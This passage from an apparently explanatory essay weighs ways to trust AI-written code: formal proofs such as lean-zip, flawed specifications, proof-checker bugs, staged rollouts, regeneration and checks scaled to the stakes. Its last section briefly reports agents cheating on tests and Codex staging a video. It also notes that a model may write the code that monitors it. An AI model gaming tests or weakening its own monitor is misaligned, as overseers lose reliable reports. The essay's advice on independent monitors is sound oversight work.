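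### Proving that code is correct

A *formal proof* covers every case, including those that no test tries. The specification is written as a precise mathematical statement, and a program called a proof checker confirms that the code always satisfies it. Such proofs used to take far too long to produce for most software, but AI is making them much faster to produce. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language with about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. This was a favourable task, because a translation has an exact original to match.

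A larger example is lean-zip, a library for compressing files. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison, a developer of the proof language Lean, built it with Claude in about two months and 660 sessions. Its main theorem is that compressing a file of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it always returns the original. The theorem is a few lines long, so a person can understand what Claude proved without reading the rest of the code.

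But the person has to think about what those few lines leave out. This theorem would also be true of a program that didn't compress anything and returned every file unchanged.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. A Claude agent ran 105 million fuzz tests and found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find a way to crash the part that reads the labels in an archive, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could be labelled as holding billions of gigabytes, and the program would run out of memory trying to make room for it. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs depend on.

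A specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes a mistake in the specification of an encryption library. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing. With a divisor of 16, it should add 8. The specification added 1,664, so a result that should be 0 would come out as 104. Code proved to match this specification would still have done the wrong calculation.

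Proof checkers can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a tiny fake proof of the theorem, whose real proof is enormous, because of a bug that a newer version fixes. According to the newsletter Computer Things, such faults are far rarer than the other ways in which proved code goes wrong. Its example is a function named "inc", short for increment, that subtracts one instead of adding one. The function is "provably correct" if the only requirement is that it takes and returns a whole number.

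The payroll program could be proved to meet its specification and still underpay people, because the specification could have the pay rules wrong. With a proof, people need to understand only the specification and the software that checks the proof, rather than the whole program. This helps a lot with file compression, where the goal fits in a sentence, but less with payroll, where most of the difficulty is in knowing the rules.

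### Monitoring and starting again

A team can also release code it doesn't understand and monitor it for problems. Luu suggests giving a change to a small share of users first, then checking error logs and support requests. Lopopolo defends having few checks before merging because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

This is reasonable when mistakes are obvious and somebody can undo them. Users soon complain about a broken button, but an employee underpaid by $100 may never notice, because $1,600 looks like a normal fortnight's pay. Monitoring also requires someone to decide what counts as a problem, which again requires knowing what the program is supposed to do.

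The most radical option is to treat code as disposable and have an agent rewrite it whenever it needs to change. Nobody has to maintain or understand the old version, provided the specification and tests cover everything that matters. They rarely do for an old program, because many of its odd lines fix problems that somebody ran into years ago.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, described the difficulty in a November 2026 post quoted by Willison. In just over three weeks, other people's agents had turned curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, a newer language. Meanwhile, curl's own developers had fixed just over 200 bugs, and none of the rewrites had those fixes. Stenberg expected about 200 more fixes in another month. Agents could copy the fixes across, but somebody would then have to maintain the rewrite like any other program, with nearly twice as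 many lines for a person to read.

Regeneration is more promising for small programs with a clear purpose. An agent can rebuild a clinic's reminder script in minutes if the receptionist remembers to tell it that the reminders sent on Friday are for Monday's patients.

### Matching the method to the stakes

How much people need to understand depends on how much harm a fault could do, how soon someone would notice the fault and whether anyone could undo the harm.

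| Artifact | What people should understand | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| One-off script | What the result should look like | A trial run on a copy of the data |
| Payroll workbook | The pay rules and the formulas that apply them | Team inspection, and a comparison with the old payroll |
| Hospital system that calculates drug doses | The dosing rules, the code that applies them and how to work without the system | Proof, independent tests and fixed limits on doses |
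| AI developer's monitoring code | All of the code, and what it could fail to detect | Planted violations, and a separate monitor built by other people |

Reading the code of a one-off script is usually a waste of time. Someone who wants to rename 500 photographs can run the script on a copy of the folder and look at the result. The main danger is that the script stays in use. If it does, it needs an owner and a note of what it does.

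A payroll workbook affects people every month, but a company can normally correct an underpayment once somebody finds it. The workbook's owner should know the pay rules well enough to make up difficult test cases, and a small team should inspect the formulas. Running the old and new payrolls side by side for two months would reveal any employee whose pay had changed, but not mistakes that both versions share.

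For the hospital, correcting a mistake afterwards may be too late. A fault that affects one patient in 100,000 could kill someone and still go unnoticed in any realistic number of tests. Formal proof suits this case best, because the calculation is small and the rules are fairly precise. Doctors and pharmacists would have to check the specification, and an engineer should understand the code that applies it, which matters much more than understanding the code that draws the appointment calendar. The system also needs a fixed maximum dose for each drug that works even if everything else fails, like the trading limit Knight lacked.

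Monitoring code at an AI developer is different because the model it monitors, or a closely related one, may have written it. Testing from outside is less reassuring when the model that wrote the code could know what the tests look for. StrongDM's agents cheated on tests and Codex staged a video, though no one has suggested that either had a long-term plan. A company therefore shouldn't accept a model's own evidence that its monitor works.

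If the monitor has 10,000 lines, one person can read it all in about 33 hours, and a second reader would catch some of what the first one missed. They would have to repeat part of the work after each change, which is a good reason to keep the monitor small and change it rarely. SQLite's rule that agents can suggest improvements but a person writes them would suit the monitor well.
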